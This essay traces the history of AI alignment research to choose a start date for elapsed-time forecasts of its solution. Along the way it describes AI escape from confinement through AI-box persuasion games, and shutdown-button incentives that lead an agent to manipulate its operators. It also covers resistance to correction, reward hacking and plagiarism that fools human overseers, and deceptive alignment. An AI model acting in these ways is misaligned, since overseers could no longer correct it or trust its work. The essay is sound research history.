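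Good had come closer to stating a task in a 1959 paper, which is quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2012). In that paper Good already described the explosion and thought it might lead to a utopia or to human extermination. He wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". The 1965 paper is better known, but a forecaster looking for Good's first statement of the problem should count from 1959.

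### Earlier statements

Other writers had warned about machines before either man. Wiener cites the novelist Samuel Butler, whose letter "Darwin among the Machines" appeared in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, on 13 June 1863 under the pseudonym Cellarius. Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom* describes the letter as possibly the first published argument for stopping technological progress to prevent machines from dominating humanity. Butler expected machines to become superior to people, a danger that alignment researchers would recognise, but he wanted every machine destroyed rather than made to pursue human aims. Wiener thought the machines of Butler's day were much less hazardous than those of 1960, because they supplied only power and did no thinking or communicating.

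Alan Turing came closer in time and subject. In a 1951 lecture, which lukeprog quotes, he predicted that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. This anticipates Good's concern with machines more capable than people, but in the quoted passage Turing doesn't discuss what purposes people should give them.

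Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" (1947) also has a claim to be the starting point. Its machines are instructed to serve and obey people and guard them from harm, and they do so by interfering in every part of human life and lobotomising those who resist. Wiener made much the same point two years later in an essay for The New York Times, whose editor turned down two drafts. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes from the surviving second draft, in which Wiener wrote that machines will do what people ask and not what they ought to ask. The public couldn't read that draft, so it is a poor place to begin counting attempts, but it shows that the idea was at least a decade older than the article in Science.

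| Statement | What it contains | Elapsed years | Ten-year chance (time-invariant rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Machines may become superior; destroy them | 163 | 5.8% |
| Williamson, 1947 | A well-meant instruction goes wrong, in fiction | 79 | 11.2% |
| Turing, 1951 | Machines may outstrip people and take control | 75 | 11.8% |
| Wiener, 1960 | The machine's purpose must be the one people want | 66 | 13.2% |
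| Good, 1965 | Control of a machine that surpasses people | 61 | 14.1% |

The date of the "first statement" depends on what the forecaster decides the statement must contain. A forecaster who wants the first warning would choose Butler, while one who wants the first serious account of how a machine's instructions can differ from people's wishes would probably choose Wiener. All the dates in the table except Butler's, though, give a chance between 11% and 14%.

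### Did anyone work on it between 1965 and 2000?

lukeprog lists new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe up to 1993, and calls the list incomplete. For the 28 years after 1965 it has seven dated entries, one of which is about novels alone.

Several entries explain why an easy solution would fail. In 1966, a writer named Cade argued that a government could keep control of a superhuman machine by restricting its information, but that this would make its advice less useful. In 1970, Good argued that people couldn't rely on switching off the power, because the machine might recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and eventually replace them with robots. People would therefore have to watch its "motivation". In 1993, Vernor Vinge rejected physical confinement. He asked readers to imagine being locked up by masters who thought a million times more slowly, and doubted that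 those masters could hold them for long.

These writers made some progress by ruling out bad solutions, but they offered little to replace them. Good came nearest to a strategy in 1982. An ethical machine seemed to require answers to philosophical problems that had resisted 2,500 years of effort, so he suggested that one approach might be to build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it for the answers. Like his 1965 condition, this depends on the machine being willing to help. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec accepted that intelligent machines threatened human existence but argued that people had little choice except to build them, because a more capable culture would be better able to survive other dangers.

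In 1970, Good called for an association to consider the implications of ultraintelligent machines, and he wanted the safeguards to be thoroughly discussed by 1980. The timeline mentions no such association. The first continuing forum it lists is the Extropians' mailing list, which began in 1991 and hosted hundreds of discussions. Some of the list's early archive was private, so the timeline probably understates activity in the early 1990s.

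It could also miss people who worked for years on an existing idea, since it records only new ones. But lukeprog commented that in his search of the old literature he had found no good idea that he hadn't already met elsewhere, which makes a forgotten research programme unlikely. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* similarly describes most thought on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative and dates more rigorous work to the following decade.

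### 1960 and 1965 as start dates

Of the four meanings of "start", only the first statement of the problem fits Wiener and Good well. The record shows no sustained work on it until decades later.

Whether anyone could have solved the problem in the 1960s depends on what a solution requires. If it requires mainly philosophy or mathematics, someone might have found it in 1965, although few people were looking. If it requires experiments on powerful learning systems, researchers had little to experiment on, since the leading learning systems in 1960 played checkers. If the problem itself has changed since then, failures from the 1960s may be weak evidence about the chance of solving it now.

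Wiener described a similar choice in his discussion of chess. A player who learns from past games has to decide how much of the record is still relevant, because advances in theory make earlier games less important. A forecaster who gives every year since 1960 full weight in effect treats the whole record as still relevant to alignment.

The choice between 1960 and 1965 makes little difference to the forecast. Under the time-invariant rule, it changes the ten-year chance by less than one percentage point. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the semi-informative prior gives 5.7% for 1960 and 5.9% for 1965. Few people seem to have attempted the problem before 2000, and whether to count each of those 35 or 40 years as a failed attempt matters far more.

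## The early 2000s: a small community begins sustained work

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the online chronology *Timeline of AI safety*. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which claims to have been the first organisation to work on aligning superintelligent AI as a technical problem. lukeprog's timeline lists no earlier one, though he was running the institute when he compiled it.

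Historians with no such connection also treat 2000 as a turning point. Burden and colleagues, in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, divide the subject's history into three eras. Until about 2000, writers mostly speculated. In the 2000s, a few researchers began to reason more rigorously, using decision theory (the mathematics of choosing between actions with uncertain results) and Bayesian methods, which revise beliefs as evidence comes in. The third era began shortly after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, when the field gained more funding and researchers and experiments became common.

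Burden and colleagues call the change around 2000 a "paradigm shift". They link it to a wider trend in AI research towards modelling systems as rational agents, which choose the action with the highest expected value according to their goals.

### A goal system with Friendliness at the top

The institute's first long technical work, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), was a design for "Friendly AI", its term for systems that benefit people without harming them and continue to do so after becoming far more capable than people. That last condition excludes many easy safeguards. A restriction that depends on the AI being too stupid to get round it, or on false information from its makers, will fail as the AI improves.

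He thought a "seed AI", a program that redesigns itself, would most likely become superintelligent very quickly and could then have almost absolute physical power. He wanted designers to assume that the change might take only weeks or hours, that the AI could hide unfriendly thoughts, that its code contained errors and that its programmers had made basic philosophical mistakes. He compared these precautions to designing a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks.

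Yudkowsky distinguished making an AI decide a particular case correctly, making it able to learn what is Friendly, and making it want to learn. He thought only the last was unique to Friendly AI, because every intelligent system has to acquire and use knowledge.

Yudkowsky's design relied on the AI's goal system, which predicts the results of each action, scores them and chooses the action with the highest score. Lesser goals matter only as means to greater ones, and Yudkowsky made Friendliness the top goal. The AI understands Friendliness imperfectly and has to keep learning about it from experience and from its programmers. If the programmers described Friendliness wrongly and later tried to correct the description, the AI should accept the correction as better information about its own goal. It would have a reason to resist if its top goal were instead to satisfy the original description.

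Friendly AI is a more ambitious target than alignment, because the perfect version Yudkowsky imagined would act well even if all its programmers were wrong about what acting well meant. Researchers could fail to build it and still solve alignment, so their failures are slightly weaker evidence about alignment than a simple count of years suggests.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed what a Friendly AI should aim at. He began with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is inside. Giving him box A would satisfy his request but not his wish for the diamond. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this distinction to all of humanity and to moral questions. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wish they were, and would act where those wishes agreed.

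It would weigh preferences rather than simply count votes, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, a young Friendly AI would leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down. Burden and colleagues describe the proposal as a design philosophy rather than a blueprint, and point out that it doesn't specify how much agreement is enough.

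Yudkowsky warned that arguing about which goal to give the AI was a distraction from harder work. He thought that keeping a well-specified goal intact while the AI rewrote itself was relatively straightforward in theory, that choosing a good goal was harder, and that designing a framework for a stable goal that would not automatically wipe out humanity was hardest. In one of his examples, programmers train an AI to make people smile, and it ends up with the goal of filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Nobody chose that goal, which came from the training. This makes the problem Yudkowsky described in 2004 closer to today's than the one Wiener described in 1960, in which machines follow the wrong instructions.

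### Paperclips and basic drives

The best-known example from the period comes from a 2003 paper by Bostrom, in which a superintelligent system tasked with making as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth, including everyone on it, into a paperclip factory. Yudkowsky had mentioned a similar scenario in 2001, in which an AI converts the solar system into computing hardware to solve a mathematical problem.

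The paperclip factory resembles Wiener's bottle factory, but the owner of the bottle factory could have stopped production if he had noticed the problem in time. The AI making the paperclips would try to prevent anyone from stopping it, because that would mean fewer paperclips.

Setting a limit doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the system's task is to make exactly one million paperclips and then shut down safely. As Burden and colleagues explain, it can never be completely certain that it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to keep counting, and even to turn the planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

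In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), Steve Omohundro gave a general argument for why such behaviour might arise. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve more of it if it continues to exist, acquires resources, improves itself, behaves rationally and keeps the same goal. Omohundro concluded that goal-seeking AI systems would develop "drives" towards these things, even though they are not part of the goal.

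These arguments help explain why researchers in the 2000s concentrated on goals. If a system protects whatever goal it has and soon becomes more capable than its makers, they can't rely on correcting the goal later. They have to specify a good goal, or a goal system that accepts correction, before they switch the system on. This community therefore posed the problem mainly as how to specify goals for a self-improving rational agent.

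Later critics questioned whether advanced AI would be such an agent. Burden and colleagues observe that people, the most generally intelligent species known, don't obviously maximise anything. They also report an objection from Ben Garfinkel, who compared designing AI to designing aeroplanes. Only one of the possible combinations of open and closed windows has every window closed, yet engineers build aeroplanes that way. Likewise, even if most possible AI systems would have Omohundro's drives, the ones people choose to build might not. If the critics are right, some of the work from the 2000s addressed only part of the alignment problem.

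### When the institute turned to safety

MIRI says its founders originally aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. *Timeline of AI safety* quotes the purpose the institute declared on its tax forms from 2000 to 2006, which was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute changed this wording in 2007.

Burden and colleagues say it is unclear when the institute stopped trying to build advanced AI and turned to the safety problems such AI would pose. Yudkowsky (2008) recalls in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that in late 2002 he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done. He decided that he wasn't ready to write code and had to stop. He says he had known about the problem of Friendly AI in 2001 but didn't yet believe, on a gut level, that he could fail.

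But the institute seems to have changed its mission gradually, so 2002 isn't an exact date for the change either. In 2004, Yudkowsky was still describing a plan in which his project would launch a superintelligence before anyone else did.

The change of mission matters less for the start date than it may seem, because people can work on making AI safe while they still hope to build it. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* is good evidence that the institute was doing so by 2001.

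Yudkowsky has said that most of his work from before 2002 is obsolete, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* dates from that period. But an elapsed-time forecast counts failed attempts, and an abandoned design is a failed attempt. A forecaster should exclude the early years only if the work had no chance of success or addressed a different problem.

### How few people were involved

Burden and colleagues' account of the 2000s focuses mainly on Yudkowsky and on Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Between 2005 and 2007, Yudkowsky worked at various times with three other researchers on the technical problems of Friendly AI. They published almost none of this research, partly because they didn't want to speed up AI before safety had caught up. The public record therefore understates how much work they did, though the total was still very small, with only four people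 working on it at various times.

In March 2002, Yudkowsky played an AI trying to persuade a human "gatekeeper" to release it from confinement. *Timeline of AI safety* records that he succeeded then, and again with other gatekeepers in July 2002 and August 2005. These games were a small, informal test of Vinge's claim that confinement wouldn't hold a superintelligence, and three wins by a human player are weak evidence about AI.

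A few people outside the two institutes also wrote about the problem. Hibbard (2003) objected in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* that SIAI had failed to recognise the importance of politics in making AI safe. The legal scholar Richard Posner discussed the risks in a 2004 book, apparently without drawing on Yudkowsky or Bostrom. In 2005, a symposium helped define the neighbouring field of machine ethics.

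The community also existed before the institute. lukeprog notes that Yudkowsky and Bostrom later developed ideas that members of the Extropians' mailing list had proposed. A forecaster who counts the list's discussions as work on alignment could begin in 1991. But people on a mailing list can discuss a problem for years with no one responsible for solving it. The institute had a founder who worked on the problem full-time, and it kept going. MIRI (2024) wrote that it had spent most of its 24 years on the technical challenge of building AI far smarter than people without causing a catastrophe.

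### 2000 as a start date

| Possible start | Elapsed years | Ten-year chance (time-invariant rule) | Ten-year chance (first-trial probability 1/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians' mailing list, 1991 | 35 | 22% | 6.9% |
| Singularity Institute founded, 2000 | 26 | 28% | 7.4% |
| *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, 2001 | 25 | 29% | 7.5% |
| Yudkowsky decides to stop, 2002 | 24 | 29% | 7.5% |
| Institute changes its declared purpose, 2007 | 19 | 34% | 7.8% |

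Counting from 2000 gives 26 elapsed years and an even-chance date at the end of 2052. Starting from 2001 or 2002 barely changes the forecast, so historians' uncertainty about when the mission changed matters little unless the forecaster chooses 2007.

Wiener and Good had stated the problem before 2000, but that year fits the beginning of sustained work much better than either of their dates.

It is less clear that success was possible by then. In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that more computing power would not help with Friendly AI at all. If so, someone with the right theory might have succeeded in 2000, or earlier. A reader who replied to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* thought that anyone trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. The institute may then have spent its first decade on a problem nobody could yet solve, if that reader was right.

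The case that the problem itself changed in 2000 is weaker. The paradigm shift that Burden and colleagues describe was mainly a change in how people reasoned about the problem. Good already wanted superhuman machines to aim to serve people, and Yudkowsky tried to work out how a goal system could have that aim. In any case, few people had worked on the problem before 2000, so there were hardly any earlier failures for a paradigm shift to make irrelevant.

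Davidson chose 1956 for AGI because serious research began then. By the same reasoning, the start date for alignment would be 2000, when the institute was founded, or 2001, when it published its first design, rather than the time of Wiener or Good. Either date also fits Davidson's general criterion, since hardly anyone had tried to solve alignment before then.

The years after 2000 fit less well with the assumption that every year had about the same chance of success. Burden and colleagues counted only hundreds of people working on the existential safety of AI by 2023, but that was still far more than in the early 2000s. If, for illustration, each of the 14 years from 2001 to 2014 counts as a tenth of a year, the elapsed time falls from 26 years to 13.4. The time-invariant rule then gives a 43% chance of success within ten years instead of 28%. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, the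 chance rises only from 7.4% to 8.2%.

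## 2014 to 2016: written research agendas

In the early 2000s, an outsider who wanted to work on alignment would have had trouble finding out what to do, because the few people working on it published almost none of their technical research. This changed on 23 December 2014, when MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* announced a list of open problems. The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), sets out 14 technical problems and one philosophical problem, most with a reference to further reading.

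A written agenda is a plausible start date because an elapsed-time forecast counts failed attempts, and an agenda states problems that people can attempt, which a general warning does not. One problem in MIRI's agenda is whether a machine's preferences can let its operators switch its goals without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the switch. Outside researchers could propose answers to that and publish flaws in each other's proposals. MIRI evidently wanted them to. Its web page *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, which collects the agenda with six supporting papers and a bibliography, offers the problems as a guide for "researchers eager to do early work on AI alignment".

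### Three lists of problems

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it has, how to specify good goals, and how to make the agent cooperate when its programmers correct their mistakes. They grouped their problems into six topics, and four of these concern reliable reasoning:

- Realistic world models: how can a machine learn about a world that contains the machine itself? Standard theories treat the learner and its surroundings as separate.
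- Decision theory: how should an agent work out what would happen if it took an action that it won't in fact take?
- Logical uncertainty: how should an agent assign probabilities when it knows exactly how a device works but can't calculate what the device will do? Ordinary probability theory assumes that it would know the result.
- Vingean reflection (named after Vernor Vinge): how can an agent trust a successor that is more intelligent than itself, and whose actions it therefore can't predict?

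The fifth topic is tolerance of human error, which includes corrigibility (accepting correction). The sixth is value learning, or how a machine could learn what its operators want.

Soares and Fallenstein explained this emphasis on theory with an analogy to chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can do that, but the description defines what programmers' practical shortcuts are meant to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought general intelligence lacked a description of this kind, and that the theory had to come first where mistakes could kill people.

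In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) began with the machine-learning systems of their day. They thought that discussing extreme superintelligence scenarios could lead to imprecise speculation, so they wrote about accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that designers didn't intend. They illustrated five problems with a robot that cleans an office. It should not knock over a vase to finish sooner (negative side effects), or cover up a mess instead of removing it (reward hacking). It should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, even though people can't check every decision (scalable oversight). It should not experiment by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), or assume that what worked in an office is safe in a factory (distributional shift).

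Four MIRI researchers wrote the third agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016). They chose eight topics that they thought machine-learning researchers could start on, but they required solutions that would still work for systems far more capable than any that existed. They considered a method unsatisfactory if it relied on the system failing to discover some fact, as Yudkowsky had in 2001.

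The lists overlap more than their styles suggest.

| Difficulty | Soares and Fallenstein | Amodei and colleagues | Taylor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples don't settle a new case | Ambiguity identification | Distributional shift | Inductive ambiguity identification |
| Harm to the surroundings | Domesticity (low impact) | Negative side effects | Impact measures |
| Tampering with the measure of success | Discussed under world models | Reward hacking | Generalizable environmental goals |
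| Work that people struggle to check | Not a separate problem | Scalable oversight | Informed oversight |
| Resistance to correction | Corrigibility | Mentioned in passing | Averting instrumental incentives |
| Found mainly on one list | Decision theory, logical uncertainty, Vingean reflection | Safe exploration | Human imitation, conservative concepts, mild optimization |

Taylor and colleagues write that all three agendas share the underlying challenge in the first row. The other matches are looser, though two of the agendas use the same cautionary anecdote about an evolutionary algorithm that had to design an oscillator and instead produced a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

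### Three kinds of machine

The agendas differ more in the kind of machine they assume. Soares and Fallenstein mostly consider an ideal agent with a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a score. In their shutdown problem, the agent should switch itself off when someone presses a button, but should have no reason to cause or prevent the press.

*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* explains why choosing the right score for being switched off isn't enough to make an agent safe to switch off. If the score is too low, the agent will protect itself from the button, and if it is too high, the agent will try to get people to press it. A score that makes the agent indifferent encourages it to gamble. Suppose a safe plan scores 10 and being switched off also scores 10. A risky plan scores 20 or 0 with equal chances, which also averages 10. But an agent that can force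 a shutdown whenever the gamble goes badly will get 20 or 10, an average of 15, so it will prefer the risky plan.

Researchers can study this problem with pencil and paper, because it doesn't depend on how the agent was built or what it learned. But it assumes that the agent understands its operators well enough to manipulate them, which no system could do reliably in 2014.

The cleaning robot doesn't need that understanding. Amodei and colleagues imagine training it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. Its designers could penalise breaking the vase, but they can't list everything else it might damage.

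The designers could instead penalise any change to the room, but the robot would then try to stop people from changing anything, too. A better rule would compare the room with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing, but "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the designers measure change, since a spinning fan could count as always changing or as always the same. Amodei and colleagues proposed an experiment that researchers could run at once, to test whether an agent that has to move a block through a simulated room of randomly placed vases learns to avoid the vases without being told to.

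Taylor and colleagues assume a system that learns from training but may mislead the people who judge its work. In their example of the informed oversight problem, a system trains on novels written by people and learns to write original ones, which a human reader judges. The system might copy an existing novel and reword it so that a text search finds nothing. The reader may be far more intelligent than the system and still miss this, because plagiarism is easier to commit than to detect. One suggestion was to train the system to supply a report with each novel listing the works it drew on. But nobody knew what such a report would have to contain to expose a kind of cheating that the designers hadn't thought of.

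### How the problem got its name

MIRI's drafts of the 2014 agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November, according to a MIRI staff member in the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*. The same person recalled that the computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested the term to MIRI that year. MIRI chose "AI alignment" over "value alignment" so that people wouldn't mistake value learning for the whole problem. Another contributor asked Russell about this at an event and reported that he denied coining the name.

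Russell was using the language by then. Taylor and colleagues quote his 2014 warning that a system's objectives "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". *Resolved who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, another forum discussion, traces the name to the phrase "the value alignment problem" in an essay he published that November. It reports that Yudkowsky adopted the term in 2015 and that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, used it in 2016. Christiano still preferred "AI control" for the problem of ensuring that AI systems "don't competently pursue the wrong thing", but by 2018 he had changed his blog's title from AI Control to AI Alignment. The term spread widely in 2018, when a newsletter and an online forum put it in their titles.

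MIRI changed the problem's name within four weeks, while drafting a single document, so the new name is weak evidence of a new problem. The meaning of "aligned" then changed. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". By 2016, Taylor and colleagues were asking how to align a system's behaviour with the interests of its operators, which is closer to the sense used here. A machine that faithfully served a malicious operator could be aligned in the 2016 sense but not in the 2014 sense.

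In a 2016 article quoted in *Timeline of AI safety*, Russell and Allan Dafoe wrote that Wiener had stated the problem clearly in 1960 "and we still have not solved it". On that view, the count should begin then, 54 years before the name appeared.

A name makes a field easier for newcomers and historians to find. Someone searching for early work on "AI alignment" will find little from before 2014, even though people were doing such work under other names. A forecaster who starts the count when the name appeared may therefore be measuring the age of the term rather than the age of the field.

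### What became of the agendas

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* soon led to tests. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) presented small simulated environments for problems including side effects, reward gaming, safe exploration and distributional shift. Two standard learning algorithms became good at earning the visible reward but failed the tests in which that reward differed from what the designers wanted. Neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with such problems, so their failure was expected and was little evidence of how hard the problems were. The results did give later researchers a score to improve on.

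Researchers have made progress on some of these problems. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) reports that inverse reward design, which treats the designer's written reward as incomplete, avoids side effects to some degree. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) still uses the list to explain safety problems, alongside a newer survey that added monitoring and effects on wider systems.

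MIRI's technical programme went less well. *Timeline of AI safety* records that in late 2018 MIRI announced it would no longer publish its research by default. Outsiders could then no longer see most of its failed attempts, and being able to see them had been one of the main benefits of a public agenda. In December 2020, MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In January 2024, it announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over technical research because it doubted that alignment research could succeed in time.

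The 2020 announcement was about work that began after both of MIRI's agendas, so it was not a judgment on either. But by 2024, MIRI was no longer relying on its earlier plan for foundational theory to lay the groundwork for aligned systems.

### Does an abandoned agenda count as a failed attempt?

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which was later abandoned, was a design for a complete system, so it counts as a failed attempt at something close to alignment. The 2014 agenda had a smaller aim. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that their research would make aligned systems easier to design later, and that without working designs for smarter-than-human machines it was "difficult if not impossible" to begin aligning real ones. If researchers had solved all 14 of the agenda's technical problems by 2020, they would have had something like Shannon's ideal chess player and would still have needed to build a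 practical version.

The failure of an agenda of this kind is evidence that alignment is hard only to the extent that success would have brought alignment closer, and people disagree about that. MIRI's disappointing results should be much more discouraging to someone who thinks alignment requires a theory of reliable agents than to someone who expects to align systems by training and testing them.

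Under the elapsed-time rules, a year in which MIRI's theorists got nowhere still counts as a failed year if anyone else had a real chance of solving the problem. A forecaster who thinks that chance was smaller while much of the work was foundational can count each of those years as a fraction of a year. For example, if each of the six years from 2015 to 2020 counts as half a year, the elapsed time since 2014 falls from 12 years to 9. The time-invariant rule then gives a 53% chance of a solution within ten years instead of 45%.

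This adjustment makes the forecast more optimistic because an important research programme turned out to have had little chance of success. But it doesn't account for the loss of the abandoned approach, which some researchers had thought promising. No formula based only on elapsed time can include that loss, so a forecaster has to allow for it separately.

### 2014 and 2016 as start dates

Neither year is when the problem was first stated or when sustained work on it began. Amodei and colleagues say that safe exploration and distributional shift already had a sizable body of research behind them, so even 2016 is a late start date for those parts of the problem. Reward hacking and side effects had received less attention, and most of the work on reward hacking was theoretical.

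The agendas mark a change in who could work on alignment. If a year should count as a failed attempt only when people outside one small institute could work on the problem, 2014 is a better start date than 2000. It is still a compromise, because it leaves out the four people who were already trying to solve the problem when they worked on Friendly AI between 2005 and 2007.

The case that success became possible in 2014 is weak, because Soares and Fallenstein described a lack of working designs. A reader commenting on the agenda in *MIRI's technical research agenda* even doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the machines themselves. He thought the two would have to develop together, and said that in his experience even a primitive prototype was immensely valuable for thinking about safety. If he was right, 2016 is the better date, because Amodei and colleagues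 chose problems that researchers could test on existing systems. But an experiment with simulated vases can't show whether a method works on a machine more capable than its makers, so solving the whole problem may still have been impossible.

The overlap between the lists is evidence against the remaining possibility, that the agendas replaced the old problem with a new one. Researchers who assumed an ideal reasoner and researchers who assumed a trained robot disagreed mainly about which to study first. Both groups wanted to limit side effects, prevent tampering with the measure of success and handle cases that the training data didn't settle.

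| Possible start | Elapsed years | Ten-year chance (time-invariant rule) | Ten-year chance (first-trial probability 1/100) | Even-chance date (time-invariant rule) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agenda, 2014 | 12 | 45% | 8.3% | End of 2038 |
| The two machine-learning agendas, 2016 | 10 | 50% | 8.4% | End of 2036 |
| The name spreads, 2018 | 8 | 56% | 8.5% | End of 2034 |

Starting in 2014 instead of 2000 raises the time-invariant forecast from 28% to 45%, but it raises the forecast with a first-trial probability of 1/100 by less than one percentage point. The larger figures deserve little trust, because at the end of 2017 the time-invariant rule, counting from 2016, would have given alignment a 91% chance of being solved by the end of 2027, even though Amodei and colleagues had just written that fully solving reward hacking, only one of their five problems, seemed very difficult.

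## 2017 onwards: the problem restated for deep learning

Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, soon helped to test a way of giving a machine a goal that nobody can write down. The designers of a robot that scrambles eggs would struggle to define a good result in terms of its sensor readings, but they would recognise one when they saw it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore asked people to judge a machine's behaviour and trained a neural network to infer the goal from their judgements.

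Researchers restated the alignment problem several more times over the next six years, as the systems they wanted to align changed. These restatements give the latest candidate start dates, and they differ in what would count as a solution.

### A goal learned from comparisons

The 2017 method trains two networks at once. One chooses the agent's actions, and the other, a reward predictor, estimates how much a person would like them. People watch pairs of one- to two-second video clips and choose the clip they prefer from each pair. Training adjusts the predictor to fit their choices and adjusts the agent to earn higher predicted rewards. People then compare new clips of the agent's updated behaviour.

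To connect rewards with choices, Christiano and colleagues used a formula that resembles the Elo rating system in chess. If the predicted rewards add up to a over one clip and b over the other, then

chance that a person prefers the first clip = e^a / (e^a + e^b)

For example, totals of 3 and 1 imply an 88% chance that the person chooses the clip with the higher total. If the person chooses the other clip, training changes the predictor to give that choice a higher probability. The method also assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time, which limits the effect of careless choices.

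On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 comparisons produced agents nearly as good as ones trained on the real reward. The method did less well on seven Atari games, even with 5,500 human comparisons. It never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing, but it beat an agent trained on the real score in the driving game Enduro. In the best-known result, which had no real reward to compare with, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour.

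The experiments also produced a failure like those Wiener warned about. In one test, a program replaced the people comparing clips. It preferred whichever clip had the higher real score, and it made all its comparisons at the start of training. Some agents playing Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the ball in play endlessly, because the predictor had captured only part of the goal. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

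"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" counted its method as successful if the agent earned nearly as much real reward as one trained directly on that reward. Where no real reward existed, the method succeeded if people watching the agent thought it did what they had asked. Wiener would probably have considered this progress but not a solution. He wanted people to be certain of a machine's purpose before it acted too fast for them to intervene, and approving short clips doesn't make them certain. Two-second clips of the bottle factory in his example would have shown nothing wrong, because the harm came from months of overproduction.

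Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda included value learning, so the method addresses one of its topics. But they wanted an agent that would reliably pursue good goals even when it was smarter than its operators, and the method depends on people being able to tell good behaviour from bad.

### The objective a trained system acquires

Learning the right reward doesn't guarantee that the trained system will pursue it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguished the objective that designers use to train a system from any objective the system acquires as a result.

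Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes and earns a reward for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so an agent that aims for doors and one that aims for red things will behave identically and earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, only the first will do what its designers wanted. The second may navigate just as well, but it will go to the wrong place.

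Hubinger and colleagues focused mainly on trained systems that search through possible plans and choose the one that scores best on an objective of their own. They compared this with evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced brains that care about other things, so some people decide not to have children.

They also offered a simple model of why training might produce such a system. Suppose that training can apply a total effort P to improving behaviour in N different situations, and that it costs f(x) to produce a system able to apply effort x of its own to each situation it meets. The effort applied per situation is then

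(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose P is 1,000, and producing a system able to contribute 20 uses 400 of it. With ten situations, training without search applies 100 to each, while training with search applies 80 (60 + 20). With a thousand situations, the figures are 1 without search and 20.6 with it. Search therefore becomes more attractive as the environment becomes more varied. Hubinger and colleagues warned that the model relies on questionable simplifications, and thought the systems of 2019 did not yet contain dangerous optimisers of this kind.

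Hubinger and colleagues divided alignment into two parts. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to what the designers intend, and inner alignment means matching the system's acquired objective to the training objective. A solution would have to achieve both, unless designers could prevent trained systems from acquiring objectives at all. It would also have to rule out deceptive alignment, in which a system has a different objective but behaves well during training because that serves its own ends.

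Wiener wrote of the purpose "put into the machine". In deep learning, people put a purpose into the training and can't be sure which purpose ends up in the machine. Solving both parts of the problem would still give Wiener what he asked for and would satisfy much of the 2014 agenda, though not its requirement that agents accept correction.

In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues gave the problem a more precise vocabulary and an account of how it might arise in neural networks. But it had been stated earlier, as Yudkowsky's 2004 example of the smiley faces shows.

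### Instructions in ordinary words

From about 2021, much of the work concerned large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can be instructed in ordinary sentences. Jan Leike, who co-wrote the 2017 paper and became head of alignment at OpenAI in 2021, described this work in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin. People compared pairs of written answers instead of pairs of clips, and the model learned to give the kind they preferred. The technique became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

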